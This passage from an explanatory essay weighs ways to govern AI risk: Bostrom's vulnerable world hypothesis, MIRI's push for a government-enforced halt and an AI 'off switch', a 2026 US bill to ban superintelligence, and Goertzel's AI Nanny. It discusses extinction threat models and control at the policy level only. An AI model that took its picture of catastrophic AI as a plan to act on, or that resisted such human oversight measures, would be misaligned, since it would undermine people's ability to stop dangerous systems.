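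It also doesn't show that such a system would be worth having. Bostrom says almost nothing about the disadvantages, which he regards as serious but already well known. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* calls his argument a "pro tanto" reason for more surveillance, meaning that other reasons could outweigh it. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that Bostrom considers its strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. In an online reply, *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

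Bostrom also suggests measures that require much less surveillance. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of synthesizers being sold to anyone who wants one. Such measures would not stop every black ball, but they would do less damage if the hypothesis turned out to be false.

### A halt enforced by people

MIRI now wants governments to gain time by stopping the most advanced AI research, a change its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, described in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they believed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. The institute turned to the alignment problem around 2003, to the mathematical theory of agents in 2013 and to a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote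 that the 2017 programme had "largely failed".

By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) had concluded that alignment research, including its own, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. It considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research. Its aim was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (Duleba 2024, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*). In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made this case to the general public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

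Bourgon said MIRI made the change because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because policymakers and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. If governments would not agree to a halt yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. Bourgon thought such efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan MIRI knew of.

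The halt, like Goertzel's Nanny, is meant to be temporary. Bourgon wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. MIRI would wait until people understood AI far better and could keep it out of the hands of malicious or careless users. Soares and Yudkowsky would use the time to make people more intelligent, for example through uploading, and leave alignment to those smarter people.

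In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The magazine *Reason* warned in a November headline that the bill would criminalize today's AI. It also reported that Casar now considers a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress. *Newsweek* reported that Sanders again called for a pause and a ban in early December.

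Goertzel's first premise was that nobody can in practice halt the exponential advance of technology. Neither MIRI nor the bill's sponsors are trying to halt technology in general, and people have restrained particular technologies before. Bostrom notes that only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly thanks to treaties. Turchin and colleagues add that the stigma against landmines led even some countries outside the treaty to make fewer of them. They also counted only about 200 computer chip factories worldwide, each costing billions of dollars. A halt on AI could focus on these factories, which would be much easier to control than the glass and batteries in Bostrom's example.

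Even if every technology will arrive eventually, the order can matter. Bostrom recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. People could then delay superintelligence while continuing to develop vaccines and better ways to detect disease.

Goertzel's doubts still have a lot of merit. The bill covers only the United States, and he predicted that China and Russia would see an opportunity if America stopped alone. Turchin and colleagues thought in 2019 that an agency strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban would amount to a world government, and that countries would accept one only after a spectacular AI accident. A ban has since become a serious proposal in Congress without such an accident, but an enforceable agreement between rival powers is much harder to achieve than a bill. The comparison with nuclear weapons also makes a ban on AI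 look easier than it would be, because nuclear weapons have no open commercial market, while companies can sell AI to almost anyone.

Goertzel has since concentrated on spreading control of AI more widely. He founded SingularityNET, a blockchain-based network that connects AI programs from many developers. Turchin and colleagues mention it as an example of AI without a central agent. If such a network succeeded, it would be harder for anyone to impose either a Nanny or a halt.

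A halt on AI needs much of the same international cooperation as a Nanny, but it does not require solving the alignment problem first. If a halt breaks down, people can try to negotiate another one, whereas they might be unable to correct a Nanny that goes wrong. However, a halt would not protect anyone from an engineered virus, and Turchin argues that people may need powerful AI to prevent such disasters.

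A halt is also less likely to hold the longer it has to last. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 67% chance of lasting 20 years, but less than a 2% chance of lasting the 200 years that Goertzel wanted.
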